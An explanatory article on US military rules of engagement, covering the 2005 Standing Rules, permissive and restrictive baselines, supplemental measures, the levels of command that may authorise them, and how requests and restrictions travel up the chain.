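# Permissive and restrictive rules of engagement, and who may authorise them

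## What rules of engagement are and who issues them

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from competent military authority that set out when, and within what limits, military units may use force. Nearly every modern military issues them. They determine, for instance, whether a patrol may shoot at an armed man who has not yet fired, which munitions a pilot may drop near a village, and how long a unit may hold a suspected insurgent before handing him over. Headquarters write them at length in a classified appendix to an operations order. Front-line troops may receive a version short enough to fit on a pocket card, as American ground troops did for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, according to *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*, an essay on the national security law website Just Security.

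The permanent core of the American rules is the Standing Rules of Engagement (SROE), which govern operations abroad. They are contained in instruction CJCSI 3121.01B of 13 June 2005, much of which is secret. The main public source on who may authorise what is a partly redacted copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released to a private researcher.

*Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for United States military lawyers, lists three kinds of purpose for the rules: policy, operational and legal. As policy, the rules convey the government's aims to commanders who may be out of contact with their superiors. A government that wants to keep a conflict small, or to win over opinion abroad, can put certain targets or weapons off limits. Operationally, the rules set the limits within which a commander works. They can grant or withhold a weapon or a tactic, and they can keep a force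 from provoking a potential opponent into defending itself. A unit abroad for a training exercise may have orders to use force only in self-defence, which also reminds everyone that the mission is training.

The legal purpose of rules of engagement is to turn legal duties into orders. The most important duties come from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. This is the body of treaties and customs, chiefly the Geneva Conventions of 1949, that governs how armed forces may fight and whom they must protect. Some missions also have their own legal mandate. For example, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1973 set out how much force states could use in Libya and for what purpose.

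Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law of armed conflict. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, then commander of the international force in Afghanistan, issued a directive that tightened the standards for air strikes, especially in populated areas. The law already forbade attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It did not change that year, so the stricter standards can only have ruled out strikes that the law allowed. McChrystal's reasons were strategic, since civilian deaths deprived the force of intelligence and helped insurgents to recruit. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), an article on the news site Military.com, cites later military analysis that credited the directive, and commanders' emphasis on it, with contributing to a fall in civilian casualties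 from air power.

Rules of engagement may never permit more than the law of armed conflict allows. A commander cannot make an unlawful attack lawful by ordering it, and Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) includes the same condition in its short definition of the term. The American instruction requires commanders at every level to write rules that comply with the law of armed conflict, and it requires forces to obey that law in any armed conflict, whatever its legal classification. "Loosening" the rules can therefore properly permit, at most, what the law allows but existing orders forbid.

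### The chain of command

In the United States, authority over the rules starts with the President and the Secretary of Defense. (Pete Hegseth, the current Secretary, uses the title Secretary of War, but the 2005 instruction uses the older title.) Below them are the combatant commanders, each of whom commands all United States forces in a region or function. The head of Central Command, for example, runs operations in the Middle East. In the operational chain, combatant commanders answer only to the Secretary and the President. Below them are their subordinate commanders at each level, down to the unit in the field.

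Under the standing rules, which are issued as a "Chairman's instruction", the Secretary approves the rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, promulgates them, meaning that he formally issues them to the forces. The Chairman has no power of approval of his own, although his signature closes the main text. The operations directorate of the Joint Staff, which works for him, keeps the text up to date. When a combatant commander wants something that needs the Secretary's approval, the request goes through the Chairman, and so does the notice that a commander must send after tightening rules that the Secretary has approved.

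Combatant commanders may add rules to suit the threats and politics of their own theatre, and commanders below them write rules for particular missions. They mostly use supplemental measures, which are numbered additions to the standing rules that either permit an act otherwise withheld or limit one otherwise allowed. Mark Martins, a retired brigadier general and military lawyer quoted in Just Security, counted as many as nine subordinate levels at which this can happen. The rules at each level must stay within those of the level above, so a platoon leader can be stricter than the brigade but cannot grant a permission the brigade does not have.

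Two sample messages in the released instruction show how this works in an invented crisis. Two American allies, "Purple" and "Yellow", are fighting over their border. Southern Command sends its task force in Honduras an authorisation message, with copies to the Secretary and the Chairman. American forces are to stay neutral, offer only humanitarian aid, warn American merchant ships away and keep at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts. Later the fighting dies down, but a third party, "Orange", may try to restart it. A second message changes the mission without changing the standing rules. It lifts the 50-mile limit and orders the task force to keep Orange's fighters in sight and discourage them by every means short of armed force.

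Lawyers do much of the drafting, but the commander is responsible for the rules. The instruction treats them as an operational matter, so the operations staff leads their development in a crisis, with help from the command's lawyer. The staff must also plan how to communicate the rules, whether in plain language, on cards, in special instructions for aircrews, or in translation for coalition partners.

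### Self-defence and the mission

American rules distinguish two grounds for using force. The first is self-defence. A unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit, and other American forces nearby, against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The commander does not need a superior's approval to do so, and limits on the mission do not reduce this right or duty. When individual soldiers act as part of a unit, however, their self-defence counts as part of the unit's, and the unit commander may restrict it.

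The second ground for using force is accomplishing the unit's mission. Superiors may widen or narrow this authority for political, military or legal reasons, and nearly all supplemental measures concern it.

Suppose a destroyer has orders to watch a strait. If a fast boat turns towards it and aims a missile launcher at the bridge, the captain may fire without asking anyone. But if the same boat is only passing by with weapons for one side in a nearby war, it isn't threatening the ship, and the captain needs authority from the mission's rules to stop it. Within the department, only the Secretary may approve such maritime interception operations.

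Under the instruction, American forces act in collective self-defence when they defend designated foreign troops, or designated foreign nationals and their property. Only the President or the Secretary may authorise this. A captain who may defend a nearby American ship without higher approval therefore cannot assume the same freedom to defend an ally's ship.

A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property it has designated for protection. It also includes force used directly to prevent or impede the mission or duties of American forces. *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent force against the same people and property, or the threat of force to impede the mission. Anyone from a general to a sentry may have to decide whether force is imminent, using all the facts known at the time. The instruction adds that imminent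 "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

These terms are broad. Force that impedes the mission counts as a hostile act, so the right of self-defence extends partly into the mission itself, and according to the lawyers' handbook the line between the two is not always clear. Troops should still warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw if time and circumstances allow. They may use force, including in pursuit, only while the hostile act or intent continues. They may use more force than the attacker did, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what a decisive response requires.

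A third term, *declared hostile force*, covers any civilian, paramilitary or military force, or any terrorist, that the appropriate American authority has declared hostile. Troops may engage members of such a force without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent. *Rules of Engagement* states that the basis for engagement "shifts from conduct to status". Before a declaration, for example, a soldier who sees three men with rifles beside a truck has to judge whether they are doing something like guarding a shop or preparing an ambush. After it, the soldier has to judge whether the men belong to the declared force, and may engage them if they do, even if they are asleep.

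This makes some decisions quicker, but the likely mistake changes from misreading a gesture to misidentifying a person, because the soldier is judging status instead of conduct. The law still applies after the declaration, and it protects members of the force who are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight.

Paragraph 3 of an appendix on self-defence sets out who may make a declaration, but only the paragraph's heading is legible in the released copy. The handbook confirms that this authority is limited and refers readers to the same paragraph.

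### The instruction of 2005 and its present status

The first edition of the standing rules appeared in 1994 and the second in January 2000. The 2005 edition, which replaced the second, added a separate set of rules, the Standing Rules for the Use of Force, for support to civil authorities and land defence inside the United States and for guard duties at military installations. It also made clear that the individual's right to self-defence is not absolute.

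The instruction's main text is unclassified, as are the core enclosure on the standing rules and the enclosure on how staffs develop rules. The drafters kept the core enclosure unclassified so that American officers could use it to work out common rules with allies. The enclosures on sea, air, land, space and information operations are classified Confidential or Secret, as are most of the lists of supplemental measures.

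John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, requested the instruction under the Freedom of Information Act in June 2022. The Department of Defense answered on 29 August 2023. It had found 140 pages and withheld portions of them, saying that those portions concerned military plans, weapons systems or operations. Besides the paragraph on declaring forces hostile, the department removed most of the signs by which a commander might recognise hostile intent in an aircraft or a ship, and the wording of nearly all the supplemental measures. Whole pages of the lists are blank apart from headings and unused numbers. The remaining text mostly describes which official controls which group of measures, and by what procedure.

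The 2005 instruction, CJCSI 3121.01B, still appears to be in force. Its cover describes it as current as of 18 June 2008, and a March 2017 list of directives (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017) gave the 2005 edition with the same 2008 date. Just Security, responding to a speech that Hegseth gave to generals and admirals in September 2025, named 2005 as the year of the latest update. In March 2026 *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* still treated the instruction as the basic reference. Neither of the last two sources mentions a replacement, but they are not official registers, so they cannot rule out a recent or unannounced one.

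On 2 March 2026, Hegseth told a Pentagon briefing that the United States would fight with "no stupid rules of engagement". He holds the office that approves the standing rules, so he could order a new edition. He could also keep the current edition and approve more permissive measures for a single campaign. The public would probably not see those measures, because messages that contain them are classified at least Confidential.

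## What makes a rule permissive or restrictive

People use the words "permissive" and "restrictive" for three different features of rules of engagement. A baseline is permissive if troops may do things their orders do not mention, and restrictive if they may not. A single measure is permissive if it adds to what troops may do, and restrictive if it takes something away. A whole set of rules is permissive or restrictive depending on how much it allows overall, which is usually what a politician means by promising looser rules.

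Rules of engagement can be tight even when their baseline is permissive. American troops who support foreign police in fighting the drug trade abroad come under the Standing Rules of Engagement (SROE), which have a permissive baseline. But under the instruction that the Department of Defense released, they may use force only in self-defence unless the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise. They also need the Secretary's specific authorisation to accompany the police on operations where searches, seizures or arrests are likely.

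### Two American baselines

The instruction calls the standing rules "fundamentally permissive". A commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic available to accomplish the mission, unless it needs prior approval from the Secretary or a combatant commander, or a superior has restricted it through a supplemental measure.

Berger, Grimes and Jensen (2004) applied the principle in *Operational Law Handbook*, an earlier edition of the American military lawyers' handbook. They told lawyers who draft requests for extra rules that they need not ask for every weapon and tactic in the unit, because higher headquarters will issue a measure if it wants to restrict one. They also warned that a commander does not have to seek authority for an act just because it appears on the official list of measures for subordinate commanders. Drafters choose measures from that list, and a measure has no effect until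 a commander issues it.

Permissive rules let a commander choose how to carry out a mission, but not change the mission. A commander ordered to guard a port may choose among the lawful ways of guarding it, but may not decide to seize the next port along the coast.

Reserved measures are those that only the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander may authorise. Most remain secret, but other parts of the instruction show what sort of act the rules reserve. Troops need the Secretary's authorisation to use e-mail or web pages for psychological operations, which try to influence foreign audiences, and for battlefield deception that involves breaking into communications or computer networks. In peacetime they also need it for offensive information operations that will affect foreign safety or navigation devices.

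Unlike the SROE, the Standing Rules for the Use of Force (SRUF), which cover most military work inside the United States, require troops to get the Secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic the rules do not already approve. Which rules apply depends on more than location. Unless the Secretary directs otherwise, a fighter pilot defending American airspace works under the SROE, and a guard on security duty at an American base overseas works under the SRUF.

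The domestic rules specify the purposes and circumstances for which force is approved, as well as the weapons. Troops may use non-deadly force when reasonable to control a situation, accomplish the mission, or defend themselves and protected property. They may defend other people nearby if doing so is directly related to the mission. Force is normally a last resort, and troops should use the minimum necessary.

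Deadly force is subject to two further conditions. Lesser means must have failed or be unreasonable to employ, and the case must be one of those that the rules list:

- defence of the unit, or of other Department of Defense forces nearby, against an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm;
- defence of other people in the vicinity, when directly related to the mission;
- preventing the theft or sabotage of "assets vital to national security", such as nuclear weapons;
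- preventing the theft or sabotage of "inherently dangerous property", such as portable missiles or explosives;
- preventing the sabotage of critical infrastructure that the President has designated;
- when directly related to the mission, preventing serious violent offences, stopping dangerous prisoners from escaping, or arresting people suspected of serious violent offences.

An unarmed thief who runs off with a crate of blankets fits none of the cases listed, so a soldier may not shoot him to save the blankets, even if no rule specifically forbids it.

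The list also depends on who classifies the property. Only the President can designate domestic assets as vital to national security, but a commander on the scene may classify property as inherently dangerous. A restrictive baseline can therefore leave commanders on the scene some discretion if the approved categories are broad enough.

Under the domestic rules, troops may not fire warning shots within United States territory, except to protect naval vessels. They may then fire over water to warn an approaching boat, if they have a clear line of fire and use a rifle or a crew-served weapon (one that takes more than one person to operate). They must be certified through an approved training programme, act under the direction of a competent authority, and have no other reasonable way of finding out what the boat's crew intends without increasing the danger to the ship. A unit abroad may fire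 warning shots unless someone has reserved or restricted them.

Domestic missions have no numbered list of supplemental measures, so a combatant commander who wants more authority has to write out the request, identify the plan or order it belongs to, and explain why the mission needs it. The Secretary decides, with a few delegated exceptions. For example, if someone steals vital or dangerous assets and no civilian police or security forces are reasonably available, the combatant commander may authorise troops to pursue and recover them, as long as the pursuit is immediate, continuous and uninterrupted.

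Rules that are restrictive overall can be more permissive about a particular weapon. In one of the instruction's sample messages under the SROE, which allow most weapons without a request, an American task force asks for authority to use riot control agents, including cayenne pepper spray, to protect its people and facilities during a wave of indiscriminate crime. The domestic rules already authorise pepper spray and CS gas, a kind of tear gas, in operations other than war, so troops at home may have a spray that troops abroad must request.

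### What silence means

We can use sets to state the difference between the baselines exactly. Let *Lawful* be the set of acts that the law allows and that serve the assigned mission. *Reserved* acts need approval from the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander. *Approved* acts are those that a competent authority has expressly authorised, and *Restricted* acts are those that a commander has forbidden through a measure now in force. The acts open to a unit are then:

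Permissive baseline: Allowed = Lawful − (Reserved − Approved) − Restricted

Restrictive baseline: Allowed = (Lawful ∩ Approved) − Restricted

The minus sign removes one set of acts from another, so "Reserved − Approved" means the reserved acts that still lack approval. The sign ∩ means the acts in both sets. The second formula omits *Reserved* because every act needs approval under a restrictive baseline.

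Suppose an infantry company is guarding a store of relief food in a foreign town where two militias are fighting. The mission is invented, but the rules on pepper spray, e-mail and mortars follow examples in the American documents. The captain is considering six acts:

1. searching vehicles at the gate;
2. using pepper spray on looters;
3. sending e-mails that urge militiamen to desert;
4. firing mortars at targets that no observer can see;
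5. lighting the street with flares;
6. shooting a militiaman who is surrendering.

The company's orders expressly authorise vehicle searches, although searches are not reserved. The orders also authorise pepper spray, which is reserved. Nobody has approved the e-mails, which are also reserved. The task force commander has forbidden mortar fire without an observer. The orders do not mention flares, and no authority has reserved them.

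| Act | Position under the orders | Permissive baseline | Restrictive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search vehicles | Approved, not reserved | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use pepper spray | Reserved and approved | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send e-mails | Reserved, not approved | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fire mortars without an observer | Restricted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Light flares | Not mentioned | Allowed | Forbidden |
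| Shoot a surrendering man | Unlawful | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The baselines differ only on the flares. The captain may light them under the permissive baseline because nobody has prohibited it, but under the restrictive baseline he would need authorisation, which nobody has given.

The orders do not mention the e-mails either, but here silence means no under both baselines. To interpret silence correctly under a permissive baseline, the captain has to know which acts are reserved. The American list is largely secret, so he needs either access to it or a superior who will tell him what is on it. Under a restrictive baseline, he only needs to know what his superiors have approved. The sixth act is not in the lawful set, so neither silence nor approval can permit it.

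If headquarters' messages never reach the company, it has neither approvals nor restrictions. Under the permissive baseline, it may then search vehicles, light flares and fire mortars without an observer. It no longer has permission to use pepper spray, but it may fire mortars in the way the task force commander wanted to prevent. Under the restrictive baseline, it may do none of the six things.

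The company may still defend itself, since the formulas cover only force used to accomplish the mission. But if looters take the food without threatening anyone, the company under the restrictive baseline has no approved way to carry out its mission.

Both formulas subtract the restrictions last, so a restriction overrides an approval, as it does in the American instruction. If the captain bans pepper spray inside the store, his soldiers may not use it there, even though the approval came from far above him. His ban binds only his own company, so a neighbouring company with the same mission and the same messages from headquarters can have a different set of allowed acts.

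One set of rules is looser overall than another if it allows everything the other allows and something more. With identical orders, the permissive baseline is looser for the company at the food store because it also allows flares. But if headquarters approved flares and e-mails for a company under the restrictive baseline and left the other company's orders unchanged, the company under the restrictive baseline would have the looser rules.

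Often neither of two sets of rules is clearly more permissive than the other. One campaign's rules might allow air strikes but not house searches, while another's do the reverse. Anyone who calls one set more permissive has to decide which acts matter more, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on what every rule means.

### How the labels changed places

The labels for individual measures have caused more confusion than those for baselines. The 2020 edition of the American lawyers' handbook, in its chapter *Rules of Engagement*, describes reserved measures as "generally permissive" and the remaining measures, which subordinate commanders may use without asking, as "all restrictive in nature". In 2004 Berger and colleagues had used the labels the other way round, calling the reserved measures "generally restrictive" and the remaining ones "all permissive in nature".

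Both editions describe the same system, but the 2004 labels refer to the state of the act before anyone issues a measure, while the 2020 labels refer to the effect of the measure. Two acts from the food store show the difference.

| | Pepper spray (reserved) | Mortar fire without an observer (not reserved) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any measure | Forbidden | Allowed |
| After the measure | Allowed | Forbidden |
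| 2004 label | Restrictive | Permissive |
| 2020 label | Permissive | Restrictive |

The mortar example follows one in the 2004 handbook. A joint task force commander receives rules from the combatant commander that don't limit unobserved indirect fire, meaning fire from weapons such as mortars and artillery at targets nobody is watching. To limit such fire, he adds the appropriate measure to his own message to his forces. Berger and colleagues assumed that his superiors had delegated this measure to him. By their labels, he would be using a measure from the "permissive" group to restrict his troops.

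The change in the standing rules between the two handbooks does not explain the swap. Berger and colleagues described the January 2000 edition and reprinted its unclassified text, which distinguishes measures that "authorize a certain action" from measures that "place limits on the use of force". Except for acts that need high approval, the text lets commanders use any lawful weapon or tactic that no measure restricts. The 2005 edition kept this baseline in nearly the same words. The 2020 labels fit the 2000 text better than the 2004 labels do, because "authorize" and "place limits" both describe what a measure does.

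In 2004, the word "permissive" meant that a commander could go ahead without asking, but in 2020 the same word beside a measure meant that he needed approval from someone senior first. A staff officer who learned the labels from the older book and then read the newer one might skip a request that the unit needed to make, or ask for a power it already had.

The 2020 usage is more useful, because a measure is an order and troops need to know what an order changes. It is also simple to apply, since a measure is permissive if it expands the set of acts already allowed and restrictive if it reduces that set.

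This test works better than the division in the opening letter of the 2005 instruction. The letter separates measures for acts that need the Secretary's approval from measures that let commanders limit the use of force, and it counts the measures controlled by combatant commanders among the limits. Yet the sample request for pepper spray uses one of those measures to ask for a permission.

### Measures that resist the labels

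Some measures do not change which acts are allowed. The instruction lets commanders issue a measure to authorise a particular act "if clarity is required or requested". The measure on vehicle searches at the food store is an example. Under a permissive baseline, the company could already search vehicles, so the measure is worded as a permission but is better called a confirmation. Under a restrictive baseline, the same sentence would be a true permission, because the soldiers could not search without it.

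The instruction calls for rules that avoid any hesitation about whether and how to use force, and a corporal alone at a gate at night may well hesitate without a confirmation. A confirmation can also settle a doubt about whether an act is reserved, if it comes from an officer with the power to approve that act. The captain at the food store has no such power over the e-mails, so his soldiers would still not be allowed to send them if he "clarified" that they could.

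Issuing too many confirmations also carries a risk. A corporal whose orders confirm that he can search vehicles may infer that he needs confirmation to use flares too. Enough confirmations could lead troops to treat a permissive baseline as a restrictive one, even though no one with authority over the rules had decided to change it.

Permissions with conditions are easier to classify, although they look like a mixture of permission and restriction. One of the few measures still legible in the released lists reads "Combatant commander approval of PSYOP products is authorized", followed by a bracketed instruction for the drafter to specify restrictions. It is on the list of measures that require the Secretary's approval, and it lets a combatant commander approve psychological operations products, such as leaflets and broadcasts, within the limits the drafter fills in. If the commander could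 approve no such products before and can approve some afterwards, the measure is permissive, and the conditions only determine how much it permits.

Nobody can tell whether a rule is permissive or restrictive from its wording alone. One also has to know the baseline, the reserved acts and the measures already in force. For example, the captain's orders might include two rules with the same form, "Soldiers may use pepper spray only against looters" and "Mortars may fire only at targets that an observer can see." Under a permissive baseline, the pepper spray rule is permissive because it releases a reserved weapon for one purpose, while the mortar rule is restrictive because it narrows a freedom that the company already had. Under a restrictive baseline, the mortar rule would also be permissive if the company had no other approval for its mortars.

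Orders that assign a task are the hardest to classify as permissive or restrictive. In the instruction's sample crisis, the orders to watch Orange's fighters and to warn off intruders are numbered measures from the delegated group, which the 2020 chapter describes as "all restrictive". But an order to watch someone is not a restriction in the ordinary sense, and it is more than a permission because the unit must carry it out.

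It is more accurate to split the order into three parts. It imposes a duty to watch the fighters and warn off intruders. It implies permission to do so, provided that the commander who gave it had the power to grant that permission. It also restricts the troops to means short of armed force. Treating failure to watch as an act that the order forbids could justify the word "all", but every order would then be restrictive, and the label would no longer distinguish one order from another.

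The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unclassified guide for use by any country, avoids the problem by keeping tasks out of the rules. It defines rules of engagement as authorising or limiting such things as the use of force, the positioning of forces and the use of particular capabilities. It leaves commanders to assign missions and tasks through operations orders, and it also excludes tactical instructions from the rules.

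Berger and colleagues gave similar advice about tactics. They wanted phase lines and control points, which are marked on a map to coordinate the movement of units, to go in a separate part of the order, because prescribing tactics in the rules reduces a unit's flexibility. The American sample message does not separate tactics from the rules. Anyone applying a message like it must work out, line by line, what the troops must do, may do and must not do.

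In the same message, Southern Command also lifts the 50-mile limit. This removes a restriction, but it is easy to mislabel as a permissive measure because the task force can now do more than before. The task force may sail closer in because the baseline is permissive. Under a restrictive baseline, lifting the limit would have had no effect unless the task force also had approval to sail closer in.

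## Which commander may authorise which measure in the United States

The number of a supplemental measure usually shows who may authorise it. The instruction that the Department of Defense released has one list of measures for the Secretary of Defense, one for the combatant commanders and several for the commanders below them. The wording of most measures is secret, but the legible headings and runs of spare numbers show how the scheme works.

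| Numbers | Subject | Lowest authority that may act without asking | Who may withhold the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | General | Secretary of Defense | Not applicable |
| 100–199 | General | Combatant commander | Secretary of Defense |
| 200–299 | General, including air defence, reconnaissance, movement and contact, civilians, and information operations | Subordinate commander | Any higher authority |
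| 300s | Maritime operations | Subordinate commander | Any higher authority |
| 400s | Air operations | Subordinate commander | Any higher authority |
| 500s | Land operations, including diplomatic security | Subordinate commander | Any higher authority |
| 600s | Space operations (no measures yet) | Subordinate commander | Any higher authority |

The heading over the 100s calls them "delegated" because the Secretary has passed them down to the combatant commanders, but they are reserved measures for everyone below that level.

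The headings in the maritime, air and land lists give the subjects of the measures but not who may authorise them. Their place in the table is based on a general rule in the enclosure on supplemental measures, which makes measures 200 to 699 available to other commanders unless higher authority has constrained them.

The reserved lists are short. Numbers 024 to 099 are spare, so the Secretary's list has at most 23 measures. The combatant commanders' list has at most 29, since everything from 130 upwards is spare and number 113 is unused. Together, the two lists reserve at most 52 numbered measures. The spare numbers at the end of the Secretary's list are for measures the drafters did not foresee. The space list was empty in 2005 and, according to a note, will become classified once measures are added.

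Only two of the Secretary's measures are identifiable. Number 023 concerns the approval of leaflets, broadcasts and other psychological operations products. Number 009, in the enclosure on evacuating civilians from foreign countries, allows the Secretary to authorise troops to protect, assist and evacuate designated citizens of third countries and local employees of the American government. For example, if marines are evacuating Americans from a besieged capital, their basic mission does not include a German teacher at the embassy gate. If the Secretary uses measure 009 to cover her, the marines treat her as they would an American.

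### Two classes or three levels

The instruction is inconsistent about where each list begins and ends. Its opening letter describes only two types of measure: numbers 001 to 099, which specify acts that need the Secretary's approval, and numbers 100 to 599, which allow commanders "to place limits on the use of force". On this description, combatant commanders have no list of their own, and every measure from 100 upwards is a restriction.

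The enclosures describe three levels of authority. The headings in Enclosure I, on supplemental measures, assign the 100s to combatant commanders and start the subordinate commanders' list at 200. Enclosure J, on planning, is consistent with this, although its wording is awkward. It makes available to commanders all measures that do not need approval from the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander, and it puts "(001-199)" mid-sentence. Those numbers must refer to the measures that need such approval, because otherwise every commander would be given the Secretary's own list.

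The opening letter is also inconsistent with itself. Shortly after describing the two types, it acknowledges that some weapons and tactics need a combatant commander's approval. (It also stops at 599 where Enclosure I continues to 699, but this makes no difference while the 600s are empty.)

A colonel who relied on the letter could make the serious mistake of concluding that he could issue a measure from the 100s on his own authority, when under the enclosures he would have to ask a combatant commander. The enclosures are the better guide because they agree with each other and the letter itself refers readers to Enclosure I for guidance on the measures. *Rules of Engagement*, the chapter in the military lawyers' handbook, also lists three levels of approval.

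The letter may sort measures by whether the Secretary has to approve them. He approves those numbered 001 to 099 and may leave the rest to others, so two classes would be enough. This would explain why the letter has no separate class for combatant commanders, but not why it describes all their measures as limits.

### What kind of measure the 100s are

The instruction's sample request for riot control agents is the only direct evidence of what a measure in the 100s does. In the sample, the commander of a fictional task force cites measure 110 and asks Joint Forces Command, then a combatant command, for authority to use pepper spray to protect his people and facilities from crime.

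The sample request for measure 110 makes sense only if the troops may not use pepper spray yet, because a commander can forbid his own troops to use it without asking. Measure 110 must therefore be permissive, at least as the sample uses it. The message also fits the three-level scheme, since it goes to a combatant commander for decision, with copies to the Secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

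One measure is not enough to establish what the others in the 100s do. The best public evidence about them is the handbook chapter, which was written with access to the classified list and describes all the measures reserved to the President, the Secretary and combatant commanders as "generally permissive". "Generally" allows for exceptions, and nobody can check for them in the released copy.

Riot control agents also show that the number of a measure does not always settle who decides. Aftergood (2008), in *Army Manual Describes Doctrine on Riot Control Agents*, reported that under official American doctrine only the President could authorise their use in war, even for defence. The Secretary could authorise them to protect or recover nuclear weapons. Together with the instruction, this gives the same can of spray four possible sources of authority:

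- in war, the President;
- to protect or recover nuclear weapons, the Secretary;
- to protect a task force abroad from crime, a combatant commander, if the sample request is a reliable guide;
- in operations other than war inside the United States, the standing domestic rules, with no further request.

The doctrine may have changed since 2008. Even then, outsiders had trouble finding out which rules applied in a particular place. Aftergood was responding to a newspaper report that employees of Blackwater, a private security company, had released CS gas over a checkpoint in Baghdad in 2005. A military spokesman in Baghdad refused to describe the rules then in force on using the gas.

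### How a request travels

A commander at any level may ask for a supplemental measure if the existing rules are unclear, too restrictive or otherwise unsuitable for the mission. The request goes up the chain of command until it reaches someone authorised to approve it. According to *Rules of Engagement*, any headquarters along the way may refuse it.

If a battalion commander requests pepper spray for his guards, the brigade commander can deny the request but not approve it. If he supports it, he forwards it to the next headquarters. The combatant commander can approve it unless the Secretary has withheld measure 110. If the act needs the Secretary's approval, the combatant commander must forward the request through the Chairman.

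A headquarters may also return a request because the unit already has the authority it wants. This can easily happen under a permissive baseline.

The handbook chapter advises lawyers to be especially careful about requests that need approval from the President or the Secretary. Senior staffs have already thought hard about those measures, and there are relatively few good reasons to request one. A request has a better chance if it explains what earlier planners could not have foreseen, such as a new mission that the rules do not adequately address. The chapter also recommends staying in touch with lawyers at higher headquarters, who can help with a close case or warn that a request has no chance.

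Requests normally go in a separate message rather than in the operations order, though the order's rules appendix may include measures already approved. Each message should give both the number and the wording of a measure. Either is unclassified alone, but together they are at least Confidential. A list of numbers alone reveals little to an outsider, but an officer also needs the key to use it.

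Every headquarters numbers its requests and its approvals in separate series. In the instruction's example, a combatant commander answers one unit's Request Serial One with his Approval Serial Five, then a different unit's Request Serial Three with Approval Serial Six. Each approval cites the request it answers, so a staff can match the two. The commander numbers his own requests to the Secretary in another series.

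These numbers help a unit work out which rules are current, but they are not a complete check. If a unit receives Approval Serial Four and then Serial Six, it may have missed Serial Five, or that message may have gone to someone else. The handbook chapter tells lawyers to review the message traffic periodically and ask their counterparts at higher headquarters about changes, particularly in the first days of an operation, when the rules may change quickly.

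The combatant commander then takes the measures the President or the Secretary has approved, adds measures from his own list, and sends them all to a task force. The task force commander adds his own and distributes the whole set. Aircrews also have to check the air commander's special instructions, which typically contain supplemental measures too.

### Restricting, withholding and notifying

A commander at any level may restrict rules that the Secretary has approved without asking first, but he must notify the Secretary, through the Chairman, as soon as practicable. For example, if the Secretary has authorised a task force to board suspicious ships, its commander may forbid boarding at night because his crews lack training, and the ban applies as soon as he issues it. If time is critical, he notifies the Secretary and the Chairman at the same time. If he cannot, he notifies the Secretary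 first and the Chairman as soon as possible afterwards.

Read literally, this duty covers restrictions "at all levels" on any rules that the Secretary has approved, including the Standing Rules of Engagement (SROE). A captain who stops his company from firing mortars without an observer is restricting a freedom that comes from the SROE, so notice of his ban should reach the Secretary's office. A separate provision requires combatant commanders to report all supplemental measures that do not need the Secretary's approval. It covers permissions as well as restrictions, so a combatant commander who grants measure 110 must report it too.

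The legible text sets no threshold below which a restriction is too small to report. The handbook chapter also treats notice of a tighter rule as mandatory, with no threshold. It adds that notices go up through command channels, so the captain would report to his own superior rather than to the Pentagon.

A superior who withholds a measure stops lower commanders from issuing it, whereas a superior who restricts an act stops the troops from doing it. Withholding must be explicit. Otherwise, combatant and subordinate commanders may still issue the measures on their respective lists.

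How withholding a measure affects the troops depends on the kind of measure. If the Secretary withholds measure 110, combatant commanders can no longer authorise the use of pepper spray under it, and the troops have less freedom than they might have had. But if a combatant commander withholds the measure that limits unobserved mortar fire, task force commanders can no longer impose that limit, and the troops keep a freedom that a cautious superior might have removed. *Rules of Engagement* confirms that commanders sometimes prevent lower levels from modifying or restricting the rules. A task force commander could presumably still decide against unobserved mortar fire in a particular battle, since permission to use a weapon does not oblige him to use it.

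Unit commanders may also use supplemental measures to limit individual self-defence by members of their units.

### The planning cell

The instruction makes the rules part of operational planning from the start, because a staff that waits for a crisis to discover which measures it lacks may receive them too late. It allows commanders at any level to set up a planning cell for the rules, run by the operations director with help from the command's lawyer. The cell refines the rules that emerge from the main planning group and turns them into requests or authorisations. The handbook chapter recommends including people from every section of the staff, because a lawyer working alone would not know enough about the weapons and the plan.

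The staff first collects the rules and limits that already apply, including the standing rules, the combatant commander's rules for the theatre, and any supplemental measures that higher headquarters has approved for the mission. It also checks American and international law, the law of the host country, United Nations resolutions, and the rules of any coalition partners.

The staff then works out what each possible plan would require. Suppose a task force has to protect a warehouse in a town with a lot of violent crime. One plan uses small patrols with pepper spray, and another uses twice as many guards without it. The first plan needs measure 110, which the task force commander cannot authorise. When the staff compares the plans, it has to consider what would happen if the combatant commander refused the measure. The patrols might then have no option between shouting and shooting, and the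 larger guard would be safer even if it cost more.

During war-gaming, the staff tests each plan against likely enemy moves. Planners look for powers that higher headquarters normally keep but subordinate commanders would need, for instance because an officer would have to decide within minutes and approval would take a day. When the staff recommends a plan to the commander, it also identifies any measures that the President or the Secretary would have to approve. The rules must cover every phase of the operation, from deterrence before any fighting to the period after the fighting ends.

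After the operation starts, the staff still has to catalogue requests and approvals, monitor training on the rules, make sure the whole force is using the latest serial, and process changes quickly.

### The Purple–Yellow messages

The instruction's two sample authorisations show how a combatant commander changes the rules during a mission. In a fictional border conflict between two allies, Purple and Yellow, Southern Command sends its task force Authorization Serial One during the fighting. It sends Serial Two after the fighting has died down, when a third party, Orange, may try to restart it.

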